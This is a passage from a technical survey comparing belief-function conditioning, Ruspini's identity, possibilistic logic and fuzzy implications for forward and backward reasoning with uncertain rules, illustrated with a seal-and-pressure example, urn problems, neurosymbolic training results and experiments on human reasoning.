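This can also happen with the seal rule, as on the repair bench from the section on conditional probability, where half of the machines with steady pressure had a failed seal. If a reliable gauge shows steady pressure, the encoding still gives a belief of 0.9 that the seal is sound. Because so many seals on the bench have failed, steady pressure is evidence that the rule's hidden condition is false. If the condition is true for 90% of machines whatever the state of their seals, and the pressure of sound machines doesn't depend on it, then it is true for only 81 of the 180 machines with steady pressure,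 or 45%. A belief of 0.9 therefore need not be a lower bound on how often the conclusion is true.

Wilson replies that some rules should work only forwards, as the rule does in Smets and Hsia's second version. Either approach leaves the belief that Joe is not intelligent at 0, which removes the bad conclusion but only by giving up modus tollens for the rule. A rule's strength does not determine whether it should work only forwards. Smets and Hsia leave that choice to the application, so the expert has to specify the rule's direction as well as its strength.

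Pearl also asked whether belief functions could express the missing fact that weight and intelligence are independent, and guarantee that Joe's weight would not count against his intelligence. In his rejoinder, he credited only Wilson with addressing this seriously. Wilson accepted that exceptions to conflicting rules are not independent, and therefore that such rules should not be combined with Dempster's rule. Kłopotek later found that two kinds of belief-function network, Zhu and Lee's and Smets's, cannot capture the dependence and independence that a Bayesian network represents. Shenoy and Shafer's networks can represent how a Bayesian network factorizes a distribution.

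Rules with nearly certain strengths don't solve this problem either. If Joe is fat, he must break one of the two rules if he is intelligent, but he breaks neither if he is unpopular and not intelligent. The 1995 method therefore makes it nearly certain that he is not intelligent, and System Z reaches the same conclusion.

This conclusion does not follow in Adams's stricter system, which accepts only what follows for all probabilities close to 1. But in that system "red birds fly" does not follow from "birds fly" either, because red birds might be exceptions. We can infer that red birds fly only if we assume that being red makes no difference to flying. But to avoid the conclusion about Joe, we have to let his weight affect how well the rule about intelligence applies to him. We cannot tell from the strengths of the rules which of these assumptions to make.

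## How do the patterns work when fact and rule share one body of evidence?

Dempster's rule assumes that the fact and the rule come from two sources, either of which could be unreliable while the other is sound. Often both come from the same source. Suppose a workshop's records show that at least 80% of machines of some type have a failed seal, and that at least 90% of those with a failed seal lose pressure. The two figures constrain the same unknown probabilities, so we need to find the values that satisfy both constraints.

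Ruspini studied this problem in 1986. For a single body of evidence, he wanted a method that kept ignorance separate from uncertainty, worked backwards as well as forwards, and did not depend on the order in which a program applied its rules. He reserved Dempster's rule for estimates from different, independent evidence. *The Logical Foundations of Evidential Reasoning* (Ruspini, 1986) derived a generalisation of that rule from probability theory and stated the independence assumptions it needs.

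### When does a rule add information?

Ruspini starts with a lower bound on the probability of every statement. We write Bel(X) for this bound, although the bounds don't have to form a belief function. The upper bound is Pl(X) = 1 − Bel(not-X). A rule sets a minimum conditional probability, such as P(B|A) ≥ 0.9. The bounds are consistent with the rule if every probability distribution that respects the bounds also respects the rule, in which case the rule adds no information. Otherwise we have to raise some of the lower bounds, and the raised bounds are our conclusions.

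If we know only that Bel(A) = 0.8, the bounds allow a distribution in which every seal has failed and the pressure never drops. The seal rule excludes this distribution, so the lower bound on the probability of a pressure drop rises.

To find out how far, Ruspini generalises the law of total probability. Let c be the lowest possible value of P(X|A) and d the lowest possible value of P(X|not-A). Since P(A) lies somewhere between Bel(A) and Pl(A),

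Bel(X) ≥ the lowest value of c × p + d × (1 − p), for p between Bel(A) and Pl(A)

The lowest value is always at one end of the range. Ruspini calls this a generalised identity and says it preserves the relationships between antecedent and consequent that modus ponens and modus tollens depend on. The paper gives no example, but we can check the claim with the seal.

For modus ponens, let X be the pressure drop. Then c is 0.9, and d is 0 because no rule covers sound seals. The lowest value is at p = 0.8, so Bel(B) is at least 0.72.

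For modus tollens, we know that Bel(not-B) = 0.7. Using the pressure drop as X gives nothing this time, because Bel(A) is 0. But the identity holds for every statement, including "not A, or B". This is certainly true of a sound seal, so d is 1, and it is true of a failed seal whenever the pressure drops, so c is 0.9. The lowest value is at p = Pl(A), which gives

Bel(not A, or B) ≥ 1 − 0.1 × Pl(A)

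At first Pl(A) is 1, so the right side of the inequality is 0.9. Since "not A, or B" and not-B together imply not-A, Bel(not-A) is at least 0.9 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.6, which is the bound on the material reading. Pl(A) is then at most 0.4, so the right side rises to 0.96. This raises the lower bound on Bel(not-A) to 0.66. The next round raises it to 0.666, and the bounds approach 2/3, which is Wagner's bound from the conditional reading.

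The identity therefore supports both patterns, as well as reasoning by cases. For Pearl's old machine, whose two rules have strengths 0.9 and 0.8, the lowest value is 0.8 whatever we know about the seal, whereas Dempster's rule gave 0.72.

### Two ways to condition a belief function

Checking consistency directly means finding the lowest value of P(B|A) that the bounds allow. There are two well-known formulas for conditioning a belief function on A. The one that follows from Dempster's rule, which we used for conditional embedding, can also be written as

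Bel(B|A) = 1 − Pl(A and not-B) / Pl(A)

The alternative is

Bel(B|A) = Bel(A and B) / [Bel(A and B) + Pl(A and not-B)]

*A new approach to updating beliefs* (Fagin and Halpern 2013, first published around 1990) defines conditional belief as the lowest P(B|A) among all distributions within the bounds. P(B|A) is lowest when "A and B" is as improbable as the bounds allow and "A and not-B" is as probable as they allow, which gives the second formula. The paper's main result is that these conditional beliefs again form a belief function. Fagin and Halpern thank Ruspini for pointing out that the formula is already in Dempster's 1967 paper, where they say it was "lost in a welter of notation".

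Fagin and Halpern's formula and Dempster's formula give different answers to the three prisoners problem. One of three prisoners, chosen at random, will be pardoned, and the other two will be executed. The first prisoner asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will be executed, and the jailer truthfully names the second. If the first prisoner is the one pardoned, the jailer could have named either of the others, and we don't know how the jailer chooses. Fagin and Halpern's formula puts the first prisoner's chance of a pardon between 0 and 1/2, which is exactly the range we get by varying how the jailer chooses. Dempster's formula gives 1/2, which is correct only if the jailer names the second prisoner whenever possible. If the jailer chooses at random, the chance stays at 1/3.

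Dempster's formula assumes that any mass that could fall inside the condition does. In the seal example, all the mass that leaves open whether the seal has failed would go to failed seals once we condition on A. Ruspini had called the same assumption "optimistic".

Dezert, Tchamova and Han (2018), in *Total Belief Theorem and Generalized Bayes' Theorem*, make the same comparison with an urn in which 1/3 of the balls are red and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Somebody draws a ball and tells us it is not black. If there are no yellow balls, it must be red, and if there are no black ones, it is red with probability 1/3. Fagin and Halpern's formula gives this range, 1/3 to 1, whereas Dempster's gives exactly 1/3. Dezert, Tchamova and Han conclude that Dempster's conditioning is incompatible with probability theory.

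This matters only if beliefs are meant to be bounds on an unknown probability. Dubois and Prade (2013), in *Updating with belief functions, ordinal conditional functions and possibility measures*, defend Dempster's formula for beliefs that measure how certain the evidence makes us. They object that Fagin and Halpern's formula can turn updating into "oblivion rather than learning". For example, if we use the standard encoding of the seal rule and learn that the seal has failed, Dempster's formula gives a pressure drop a belief of 0.9, the strength of the rule. Fagin and Halpern leave this case undefined, because the rule alone gives no belief in A. If we apply their formula anyway, as Dubois and Prade do, the rule has no effect and a pressure drop gets belief 0 and plausibility 1, since the whole mass on "not A, or B" might have belonged to sound seals.

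*Jeffrey's rule of conditioning generalized to belief functions* (2013) describes a distinction, which it credits to Dubois and Prade, that helps to decide between the formulas. In revision, we receive new information, as when we open a machine and find a failed seal. In focusing, we learn nothing new and only consider a subset of the cases. Finding a rule's strength in Ruspini's problem involves focusing, because the strength describes the machines with failed seals within the same records. We therefore want the range that the records allow, which Fagin and Halpern's formula gives.

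Their formula also satisfies the weaker version of Pearl's sandwich principle, which Dempster's formula can violate. But when we condition on one fact and then another, the result can depend on the order, which never happens with Dempster's formula.

### Comparing the conditions on the seal rule

Ruspini's optimistic condition requires Dempster's conditional belief in B to be at least as high as the rule's strength. For the seal rule this means

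Pl(A and not-B) ≤ 0.1 × Pl(A)

The optimistic condition gives the same inequality as the identity did when we applied it to "not A, or B", so it also gives 0.667 for modus tollens. For modus ponens it gives a lower value than the identity. If we have no evidence that the seal is sound, Pl(A) is 1, and a failed seal with steady pressure can have plausibility 0.1. The mass of 0.8 on failed seals then needs to include only 0.70 on "A and B". For example, masses of 0.70 on "A and B", 0.10 on A and 0.20 on "not A, or B" meet the condition and give Bel(B) = 0.70, but the identity requires 0.72. Ruspini warned that bounds that meet the optimistic condition may violate the identity, as happens here.

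The general condition makes no additional assumption and uses the other formula. Ruspini writes its denominator as 1 + Bel(A and B) − Bel(not A, or B), which is the same as Fagin and Halpern's because 1 − Bel(not A, or B) is Pl(A and not-B). For the seal rule it becomes

Pl(A and not-B) ≤ Bel(A and B) / 9

In the forward case, the mass of 0.8 on failed seals has one part on "A and B" and another that leaves steady pressure possible. The second part is at most a ninth of the first, so the first is at least 0.72. In the backward case, Bel(A and B) is at most 0.3, so the plausibility of a failed seal with steady pressure is at most 0.033. At least 0.667 of the 0.7 mass on steady pressure must therefore be on sound seals.

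For comparison, the table includes geometric conditioning, which divides Bel(A and B) by Bel(A). *A geometric approach to conditioning belief functions* (Cuzzolin, 2021) attributes this formula to Suppes and Zanotti.

| Condition | What it requires of the seal rule | Lowest Bel(B), forwards | Lowest Bel(not-A), backwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | Bel(A and B) ≥ 0.9 × Bel(A) | 0.72 | 0 |
| Optimistic (Dempster) | Pl(A and not-B) ≤ 0.1 × Pl(A) | 0.70 | 0.667 |
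| Ruspini's identity | both of the above | 0.72 | 0.667 |
| General (Fagin and Halpern) | Pl(A and not-B) ≤ Bel(A and B) / 9 | 0.72 | 0.667 |

Modus tollens fails under geometric conditioning because steady pressure gives no reason to believe that any seal has failed. Bel(A) can therefore stay at 0, and the geometric condition then imposes no constraint. The identity also applies to the statement "A and B", so it includes the geometric condition.

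The identity and the general condition both give the sharp probability bounds, but the general condition also excludes distributions that the premises allow. If every seal has failed and a tenth of the machines keep their pressure, P(A) is at least 0.8 and P(B|A) is 0.9, as the premises require, and P(A and not-B) is 0.10, the highest value they allow. The lowest value they allow for P(A and B) is 0.72, which occurs when P(A) is 0.8. With these two limits as bounds, the formula gives 0.72/(0.72 + 0.10) = 0.878, below the required 0.9. No distribution that satisfies the premises reaches both limits, but the bounds alone don't show this. To meet the general condition, we would have to lower the 0.10 or raise the 0.72, and the premises don't justify either change.

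The same happens with modus tollens. Bel(not-A) can be as low as 0.667 only if we commit the full 0.3 on a pressure drop to failed seals. If we commit none of it, Bel(not-A) must be 0.70. So there is no single least committed set of bounds that meets the general condition. Fagin and Halpern illustrate the underlying problem with a smaller example. If two outcomes are known to be equally probable, each with a probability between 1/4 and 1/2, the bounds preserve the range but not the equality. The identity avoids this problem here because, in both directions, it requires exactly the bounds that the premises imply.

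The forward results agree if P(A) is known to be exactly 0.8. Then Pl(A) is also 0.8, the optimistic condition limits a failed seal with steady pressure to 0.08, and all the conditions give 0.72. Fagin and Halpern explain that the two ways of conditioning agree when the condition has an exact probability, because no mass is left undecided between A and not-A.

*The Total Belief Theorem* (Zhou and Cuzzolin, 2017), which cites Ruspini's work as a precursor, proves a related result for Dempster's formula. For any beliefs about the antecedent and any conditional beliefs, some joint belief function reproduces both. It is unique if the beliefs about the antecedent are exact probabilities, but generally not otherwise. In the seal example, the masses above with Bel(B) = 0.70 are one solution, and combining the fact and the rule with Dempster's rule gives another, with Bel(B) = 0.72. A third puts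 mass 0.8 on "A and B", 0.1 on "not A, or B" and 0.1 on all four cases, which gives Bel(B) = 0.80. The range from 0.70 to 0.80 is the same as for two sources whose dependence is unknown. So the product 0.72 requires independence as well as Dempster's way of conditioning.

### Moving the masses in one pass

Ruspini also proposes a formula that works directly on masses and needs only a single pass. It updates the mass on a set X as follows:

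new m(X) = m(X) + the sum of m(Y) × s(Y, X) over all larger sets Y that contain X − m(X) × the sum of s(X, Z) over all smaller sets Z inside X

The first term is the old mass on X, the second is what X gains from less specific sets, and the third is what it loses to more specific ones. The number s(Y, X) is the share of Y's mass that moves to X. To find it, we

1. divide Y into separate cases, such as failed and sound seals;
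2. look up, for each case, the conditional mass on the part of X that lies in that case;
3. take the smallest of these conditional masses;
4. repeat this for every possible division of Y and keep the largest result.

In the forward example, the masses are 0.8 on A and 0.2 on all four cases. Given A, the rule puts 0.9 on a pressure drop, so "A and B" gets 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and 0.08 stays on A. To split the 0.2, we divide the four cases into failed and sound seals. The statement "not A, or B" has conditional mass 0.9 if the seal has failed and 1 if it is sound. We use the smaller value, so the statement gets 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 and 0.02 stays on all four cases. Dempster's rule gives the same four masses, so Bel(B) is again 0.72.

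We have corrected an apparent misprint in the last sum, where the paper divides the smaller set Z into cases instead of X. In the printed version, A would lose its whole mass twice, once to "A and B" and once to "A and not-B", and would end up with a mass of −0.8.

Even with the correction, the formula can fail to produce a belief function when there are rules for both cases, although Ruspini says that it always produces one. For Pearl's old machine, with strengths of 0.9 and 0.8 and no inspection, the whole mass starts on the set of all four cases. The formula moves 0.8 to B, 0.2 to "not A, or B" and 0.1 to "A or B". These shares add up to 1.1, which leaves a mass of −0.1 on the original set. The smallest conditional mass is a sensible share for each set separately, but the shares can add up to more than the mass available.

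Ruspini states that the formula includes both modus ponens and modus tollens. He gives no derivation or example, and a direct calculation with the seal rule does not support the claim for modus tollens. The evidence puts 0.7 on not-B. To move any of this mass to "not-A and not-B", we need conditional masses for some division of not-B into cases. If we divide it into failed and sound seals, the failed seals contribute nothing to "not-A and not-B", so the smallest value is 0. If we leave it undivided, we need conditional masses given not-B, which the rule "if A then B" does not supply. In both cases the 0.7 stays on not-B, and Bel(not-A) is 0.

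We can obtain the right answer by adding the reversed rule "if not-B, then not-A". In the running example, the bound that Castronovo and colleagues proved gives this rule a strength of at least 0.952. If we enter 0.952 as the conditional mass, "not-A and not-B" receives 0.7 × 0.952 = 0.667, the sharp bound. But we have then already done the modus tollens in calculating the 0.952. Because that figure depends on P(not-B), we would have to recalculate it whenever the evidence about the pressure changed.

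### Forward bounds and the urn example

Heendeni and colleagues returned to the problem in 2014 and derived bounds for modus ponens from Fagin and Halpern's formula. The derivation has two steps. In the first, the belief in A is at most Bel(A and B) + Pl(A and not-B), which is the denominator of the formula, so

Bel(A and B) ≥ Bel(A) × Bel(B|A)

The same holds for not-A. In the second step, belief in B is at least the sum of the beliefs in "A and B" and in "not-A and B". Hence

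Bel(B) ≥ Bel(A) × Bel(B|A) + Bel(not-A) × Bel(B|not-A)

Applying the same inequality to not-B gives an upper bound on Pl(B). If nothing is known about the cases without A, the second product is 0, and the lower bound on Bel(B) is Bel(A) × Bel(B|A).

Heendeni and colleagues illustrate the bounds with three urns of ten balls each. The first and third urns each hold 3 red balls, 5 black and 2 of unknown colour, and the second holds 5 red, 2 black and 3 unknown. Somebody draws a ball from the first urn, then draws another from the second urn if the first ball was red and from the third if it was black. The question is how probable it is that the second ball is red.

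The first ball is red with a probability between 0.3 and 0.5. The rule "if the first ball is red, so is the second" has a strength between 0.5 and 0.8. If the first ball is black, the second is red with a probability between 0.3 and 0.5. The probability that the second ball is red is therefore at least 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.36 and at most 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65.

| Method | Probability that the second ball is red |
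|---|---|
| All possible urn contents | 0.36 to 0.65 |
| Ruspini's identity | 0.36 to 0.65 |
| Conditional embedding | 0.33 to 0.67 |
| Heendeni and colleagues, both rules | 0.30 to 0.69 |
| Heendeni and colleagues, only the rule for a red first ball | 0.15 to 0.94 |

The methods that use both rules differ only in how they treat the two balls of unknown colour in the first urn, which carry a mass of 0.2. One of the two rules applies to each of these balls, so each leads to a red second ball with probability at least 0.3, the lower of the two minimum strengths. Ruspini's identity therefore adds 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 to the 0.30 from the balls of known colour. Conditional embedding multiplies the two strengths, as in Pearl's examples, and adds 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.03. Heendeni and colleagues add nothing, because they drop the mass that supports B without deciding between A and not-A. Dezert and colleagues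 keep that mass as a separate term in their total belief theorem, which makes the inequality an equation.

Conditional embedding gives an interval 0.34 wide here, about 17% wider than the exact interval's 0.29. This loss is typical in size, since Sangalli and colleagues found an average of about 19% for a single step with two-valued variables and randomly generated probability ranges.

The urns also show that a rule's strength can differ from the conditional belief given by Fagin and Halpern's formula. The probability that both balls are red is at least 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, and the probability of a red ball followed by a black one is at most 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. From these bounds, the formula gives 0.15/(0.15 + 0.25) = 0.375 for the rule that a red first ball is followed by a red second ball, although the second urn guarantees 0.5. As with the seal, the two extremes belong to different contents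 of the urns. An expert's rule strengths are therefore worth storing alongside the bounds, because we cannot always recover them from the bounds.

Heendeni and colleagues give no bounds for modus tollens, but their inequality implies that Bel(A) cannot exceed Bel(B) divided by the rule's strength. If belief in steady pressure is 0.7, belief in a pressure drop is at most 0.3, so with a rule strength of 0.9, belief in a failed seal is at most 0.3/0.9 = 0.333. This does not give us any belief that the seal is sound, because the inequality also holds when Bel(A) = 0 and we have no opinion about the seal. To reach a belief of 0.667 that the seal is sound, we also need to limit the plausibility that the seal has failed while the pressure is steady, as Ruspini's conditions do.

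## Do necessity degrees and fuzzy truth degrees keep both patterns?

The methods so far attach numbers to statements that are either true or false, and the number describes how sure we can be. Vague statements can be partly true. We may measure a seal's wear exactly and still find it true only to degree 0.8 that the seal is "badly worn". That degree describes how true the statement is and involves no uncertainty. *Automated Reasoning Using Possibilistic Logic* (2013) uses possibilistic logic for statements that are uncertain but not vague, and leaves vague ones to fuzzy logic.

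### A chain as strong as its weakest link

Possibilistic logic dates from the mid-1980s. It gives each case a degree of possibility π between 0 and 1, which measures how well the case fits what we know. At least one case must have degree 1. Two measures follow for any statement X:

Π(X) = the highest π among the cases where X is true

N(X) = 1 − Π(not-X)

*The Probability of a Possibility* (2013) interprets N(X), the necessity of X, as how surprised we would be if we had to give up X.

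A necessity measure is a belief function whose sets with mass are nested, so that each contains all the smaller ones. The sets that imply X are then the smallest ones, up to some size, and the same holds for Y. Whichever statement has fewer such sets therefore determines how many imply both:

N(X and Y) = the smaller of N(X) and N(Y)

Both patterns follow from this. A and "not A, or B" together imply B, and a statement is at least as necessary as anything that implies it. Hence

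N(B) ≥ the smaller of N(rule) and N(A)

N(not-A) ≥ the smaller of N(rule) and N(not-B)

The running example gives 0.8 for a pressure drop and 0.7 for a sound seal. *On the Semantics and Automated Deduction for PLFC* (2013) covers both patterns with one inference rule, resolution. The rule takes "not p, or q" with degree α and "p, or r" with degree β, and derives "q, or r" with the smaller of α and β.

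Possibilistic logic passes all five tests from the first section, and chain length alone does not weaken a conclusion. A chain of eight rules of strength 0.9 that starts from a fact of degree 0.8 gives 0.8, whereas the lower bound on the probability was 0.344 on the conditional reading and 0 on the material one. A conjunction of ten antecedents, each with degree 0.9, also has degree 0.9.

However, 0.8 is no longer a lower bound on a probability. If the degrees were probabilities, the probability of the pressure drop could be as low as 0.70.

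Possibilistic logic also cannot describe a fair lottery. Suppose there are ten tickets and each "this ticket loses" has necessity 0.9. Then "every ticket loses" also has necessity 0.9. But one ticket is certain to win, so "every ticket loses" should have necessity 0, because X and not-X cannot both be true and so N(X) and N(not-X) cannot both be above 0.

Evidence does not accumulate either. Two independent inspections that each support a failed seal to degree 0.8 together still support it only to degree 0.8, whereas Dempster's rule gives 0.96. The advantage is that entering the same rule twice changes nothing.

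In the earlier example where the inspection (0.8) and the gauge (0.7) disagree, the seal rule turns the two reports into a contradiction of degree 0.7. The usual remedy is to ignore every premise at or below that degree. This removes the gauge report, so a pressure drop keeps its 0.8, whereas Dempster's rule lowered it to 0.44. *Possibilistic Logic over a Logic of Formal Inconsistency* (2026) instead builds on a logic in which a contradiction need not imply everything. It shows that the degree of a derived statement is still the best lower bound on its necessity.

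These results are easier to accept if the degrees only rank statements, which is how *Possibilistic Answer Set Programming Revisited* (2012) mainly interprets them. The 0.8 for a pressure drop then means that the drop is as certain as the inspection. This interpretation suits an expert who can say which rules are more reliable but not how often they fail.

### Conditions on truth degrees

Fuzzy logic calculates the truth degree of a compound statement from the degrees of its parts. Necessity does not work this way, since "the seal has failed or it has not" has necessity 1 even when both parts have necessity 0.

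Fuzzy logic models "and" with a t-norm T, a commutative and associative function that is nondecreasing in each argument and satisfies T(x, 1) = x. An implication I gives the truth degree of the rule "if A then B" from the degrees a of A and b of B. I(a, b) is nonincreasing in a, nondecreasing in b, and agrees with the classical truth table when both degrees are 0 or 1. The usual negation turns x into 1 − x.

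Aguiló, Riera and colleagues (2020), in *Modus tollens with respect to uninorms*, state the conditions for the two patterns. With the usual negation, they are:

- modus ponens: T(a, I(a, b)) ≤ b
- modus tollens: T(1 − b, I(a, b)) ≤ 1 − a

Both must hold for all a and b. They guarantee that combining the fact with the rule never gives the conclusion a higher degree than it really has. Five common implications, each with its usual t-norm, give these results:

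| Implication | I(a, b) | T(x, y) | Modus ponens | Modus tollens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Łukasiewicz | 1 − a + b, at most 1 | x + y − 1, at least 0 | passes | passes |
| Goguen | 1 if a ≤ b, otherwise b/a | xy | passes | fails |
| Gödel | 1 if a ≤ b, otherwise b | smaller of x and y | passes | fails |
| Reichenbach | 1 − a + ab | xy | fails | fails |
| Kleene–Dienes | larger of 1 − a and b | smaller of x and y | fails | fails |

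Reichenbach's implication, for example, fails modus ponens at a = 0.5 and b = 0, because the product gives B a degree of 0.25 instead of 0. The failures of modus tollens all have the same cause. All five implications give I(1, b) = b, so at a = 1 the condition requires T(1 − b, b) to be 0. At b = 0.5 the product gives 0.25 and the minimum gives 0.5, so both violate the condition, while Łukasiewicz's t-norm gives 0.

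One repair is to use a stricter negation, which is 1 if the degree is 0 and 0 otherwise. Gödel's and Goguen's implications then pass, but evidence against B counts only if B is completely false. The other is to use Łukasiewicz's t-norm with every implication. Both conditions then reduce to I(a, b) ≤ 1 − a + b, which all five satisfy, but two premises of degree 0.5 now give the conclusion no support.

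Failing the modus tollens condition does not make a rule useless backwards. It only means that T overstates the conclusion for some degrees. We can instead look for the lowest degree of the conclusion that the rule allows. For modus ponens, *Modus Ponens Generating Function in the Class of ^-valuations of Plausibility* (2013) gives this value a name, the modus ponens generating function. With a rule of degree at least 0.9, the running example gives:

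| Implication | Forwards: B at least | Backwards: not-A at least |
|---|---|---|
| Łukasiewicz | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Goguen | 0.72 | 0.667 |
| Gödel | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Reichenbach | 0.875 | 0.857 |
| Kleene–Dienes | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Łukasiewicz's values equal the lower bounds under the material reading. Goguen's equal the lower bounds under the conditional reading, because b/a corresponds to P(B|A). Gödel's equal the necessity degrees. The Kleene–Dienes implication returns the rule's strength whenever the fact's degree is above 0.1, and the operations of Núñez and colleagues had the same weakness.

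One can also be uncertain about a vague statement. *A Complete Calculus for Possibilistic Logic Programming with Fuzzy Propositional Variables* (2013) attaches certainties to statements with Gödel truth degrees, and its modus ponens again gives the conclusion the smaller of the two premises' certainties. The proof relies on Gödel's implication always satisfying the modus ponens condition. The same argument does not work for modus tollens with the usual negation.

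### Facts that only roughly match

Lotfi Zadeh, who founded fuzzy logic, wanted rules to apply even when the fact differs somewhat from the antecedent. Suppose the rule is "if the seal is badly worn, the pressure is low", and we know only that the seal is fairly worn. Zadeh's generalised modus ponens describes each vague term by a fuzzy set, which gives every possible value a degree. Let A(x) be the degree to which wear x counts as badly worn, B(y) the degree to which pressure y counts as low, and A′(x) the degree to which wear x fits the fact. The conclusion gives each pressure the degree

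B′(y) = the highest value, over all x, of T(A′(x), I(A(x), B(y)))

Suppose "badly worn" has degrees 0, 0.5 and 1 at 1, 2 and 3 mm of wear, and "low" has degrees 1, 0.5 and 0 at 2, 3 and 4 bar. Łukasiewicz's operators then give:

| Fact | Degree of 2 bar | Degree of 3 bar | Degree of 4 bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seal is badly worn | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| The wear is exactly 2 mm | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| The wear is exactly 1 mm | 1 | 1 | 1 |

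If the fact matches the antecedent, the conclusion is exactly "low". If the seal is only half "badly worn", the conclusion is vaguer, and if the seal is sound, the conclusion does not rule out any pressure.

The formula also works backwards. If the pressure is "not low", Łukasiewicz's operators give wear of 1, 2 and 3 mm the degrees 1, 0.5 and 0, which is exactly "not badly worn". Gödel's operators give 1, 0.5 and 0.5, so a wear of 3 mm remains possible to degree 0.5. This is the same failure as before, at a = 1 and b = 0.5.

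Ruspini (2013), in *Possibility as Similarity*, explains the method without any vague truth. Each pair of possible worlds has a similarity between 0 and 1, and a t-norm limits how fast similarity can fall:

S(w, w″) ≥ T(S(w, w′), S(w′, w″))

Suppose every world that fits the evidence has similarity at least 0.8 to some world with a badly worn seal, and every world with a badly worn seal has similarity at least 0.9 to some world with low pressure. Then every world that fits the evidence has similarity at least T(0.8, 0.9) to some world with low pressure. With Łukasiewicz's t-norm, 1 − S behaves like an ordinary distance, so distances of 0.2 and 0.1 add up to at most 0.3, and the similarity is at least 0.7. The lower bound is 0.72 with the product and 0.8 with the minimum.

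Ruspini presents only the forward rule, but the inequality also limits the backward inference. If the evidence has similarity at most 0.3 to any world with low pressure, its similarity to any world with a badly worn seal is at most 0.4 with Łukasiewicz's t-norm, 0.333 with the product and 0.3 with the minimum. Subtracting these from 1 gives the backward values in the first three rows of the earlier table. These numbers are not probabilities since, as Ruspini notes, being in one situation does not make a similar one more likely.

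### Training neural networks on rules

Researchers also use fuzzy operators to teach rules to neural networks. The network estimates the degrees a and b, and training can raise the truth degree of the rule by raising b, which corresponds to modus ponens, or by lowering a, which corresponds to modus tollens. The slopes of the implication determine how strongly training pushes in each direction.

Van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications*, compared these slopes and tested them on images of handwritten digits. They gave the network labels for 1% of the images, plus rules such as "if x and y both show a zero, they show the same digit". Without the rules, it recognised 95.0% of the test images.

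| Implication | Push to raise b | Push to lower a | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Łukasiewicz | 1 if a > b | 1 if a > b | 97.0% |
| Reichenbach | a | 1 − b | 96.9% |
| Kleene–Dienes | 1 if b > 1 − a | 1 if b < 1 − a | 96.1% |
| Goguen | 1/a if a > b | b/a² if a > b | 94.0% |
| Gödel | 1 if a > b | none | 90.6% |

Gödel's implication did far worse than Łukasiewicz's, and the only difference between them is that Gödel's never corrects the antecedent. With Łukasiewicz's implication, 97% of the corrections to antecedents were right, compared with 3% of the corrections to consequents. In most pairs of images, both sides of a rule are false, so lowering the antecedent's truth degree is usually correct. Van Krieken and colleagues concluded that researchers should embrace "modus tollens reasoning".

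Their longer study, *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020), also tested combinations in which all the operators matched a single t-norm. Reichenbach's implication with the product did best among these, reaching 96.5%, although it fails both conditions above. Gödel's implication, matched in this way, only equalled the network trained without rules. The best results overall came from mixtures of operators that no longer obey the usual logical laws.

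*Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* (Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues, including van Krieken, 2026) qualifies the advice about modus tollens. Its networks were trained to recognise objects in images of simple games, using rules and facts about whole episodes, such as whether the agent reached the goal, but no labels for individual objects. One rule was that if the agent moves right and stays in the same cell, there is a wall to its right. When training could change the antecedents, the network often satisfied such rules by detecting no agent anywhere. Blocking changes to the antecedents in many of the rules raised the F1 score, which is 1 for perfect recognition, from 0.25 to 1.00 in the harder game.

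The two findings are compatible. The labelled digits let the 2020 network learn to recognize each digit independently, and most of its antecedents were false. In the games, the antecedent was the evidence for the consequent, and little else kept the network from discarding the antecedent. As with belief functions, someone has to decide whether a rule should also be used for modus tollens.

When a rule has several antecedents, the product t-norm barely corrects one antecedent if another is near 0, and the minimum corrects only the lowest. According to *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026), Łukasiewicz's t-norm corrects all n antecedents as long as their degrees add up to more than n − 1. Ten antecedents of degree 0.9 don't meet this condition, because their degrees add up to exactly 9.

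Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, point to another weakness. Implications such as Gödel's and Goguen's give no correction once a ≤ b, even if a small change to the input would break the rule. Their alternative allows any real number as a truth value, with lower numbers being truer. Negation changes the sign, one form of "and" is addition, and "if A then B" has the value b − a. Both patterns then hold exactly:

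a + (b − a) = b

−b + (b − a) = −a

They tested the logic by training a network to keep recognising a digit after any small change to the image. A verification program could prove that it would for 46% of the test images on average, against 10% for the best competing method and none for the fuzzy logics. The share varied widely between training runs, and the network's ordinary accuracy fell slightly, to 96.1%. The experiments do not show how much of the gain comes from the unlimited range of values and how much from the new operations.

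## Do people draw the conclusions that the bounds allow?

An expert who gives the seal rule a strength of 0.9 rarely explains what the number measures, and a system that stores it under the wrong reading will draw wrong conclusions. Eva and Hartmann (2018), in *Bayesian Argumentation and the Value of Logical Validity*, give the example of gold that lies in one of four regions of a country, each equally likely. Somebody tells us what we already know, that if the gold is in the west, the probability that it is in the south-west is 1/2. But on the material reading the rule is false only if the gold is in the north-west, so lowering the rule's probability from 3/4 to 1/2 doubles the probability that the gold is there, from 1/4 to 1/2. Experiments on how people reason with uncertain rules can help settle which reading an expert probably has in mind.

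### When the experimenter supplies the percentages

*Human reasoning with imprecise probabilities* (Pfeifer and Kleiter, 2007) reports three experiments. In the first, 30 students in Salzburg read about a car park. Half were told that exactly 80% of the red cars have two doors and exactly 90% of the cars are red, and they estimated how many of the cars have two doors, either as one percentage or as a lowest and a highest value. The bounds for this modus ponens task are 72% and 82%, and the average answers were 76% and 83%. The other half worked on denying the antecedent, where 90% of the cars are not red and the question is how many do not have two doors.

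In the second experiment, 60 students reasoned about a cable car full of skiers and other sportsmen, some of them in red caps. In the third, from a thesis by Florian Bauerecker, the rule was worded with "if": Claudia, who works for a blood donation service, is 60% certain that if donated blood belongs to group 0, it is Rhesus-positive. An answer counted as correct if both its limits lay within the bounds, with a tolerance of five percentage points.

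| Experiment | People per pattern | Modus ponens | Denying the antecedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car park | 15 | 63% | 41% |
| Cable car | 30 | 85% | 57% |
| Blood donation | 40 | 40% to 80%, depending on the task | not tested |

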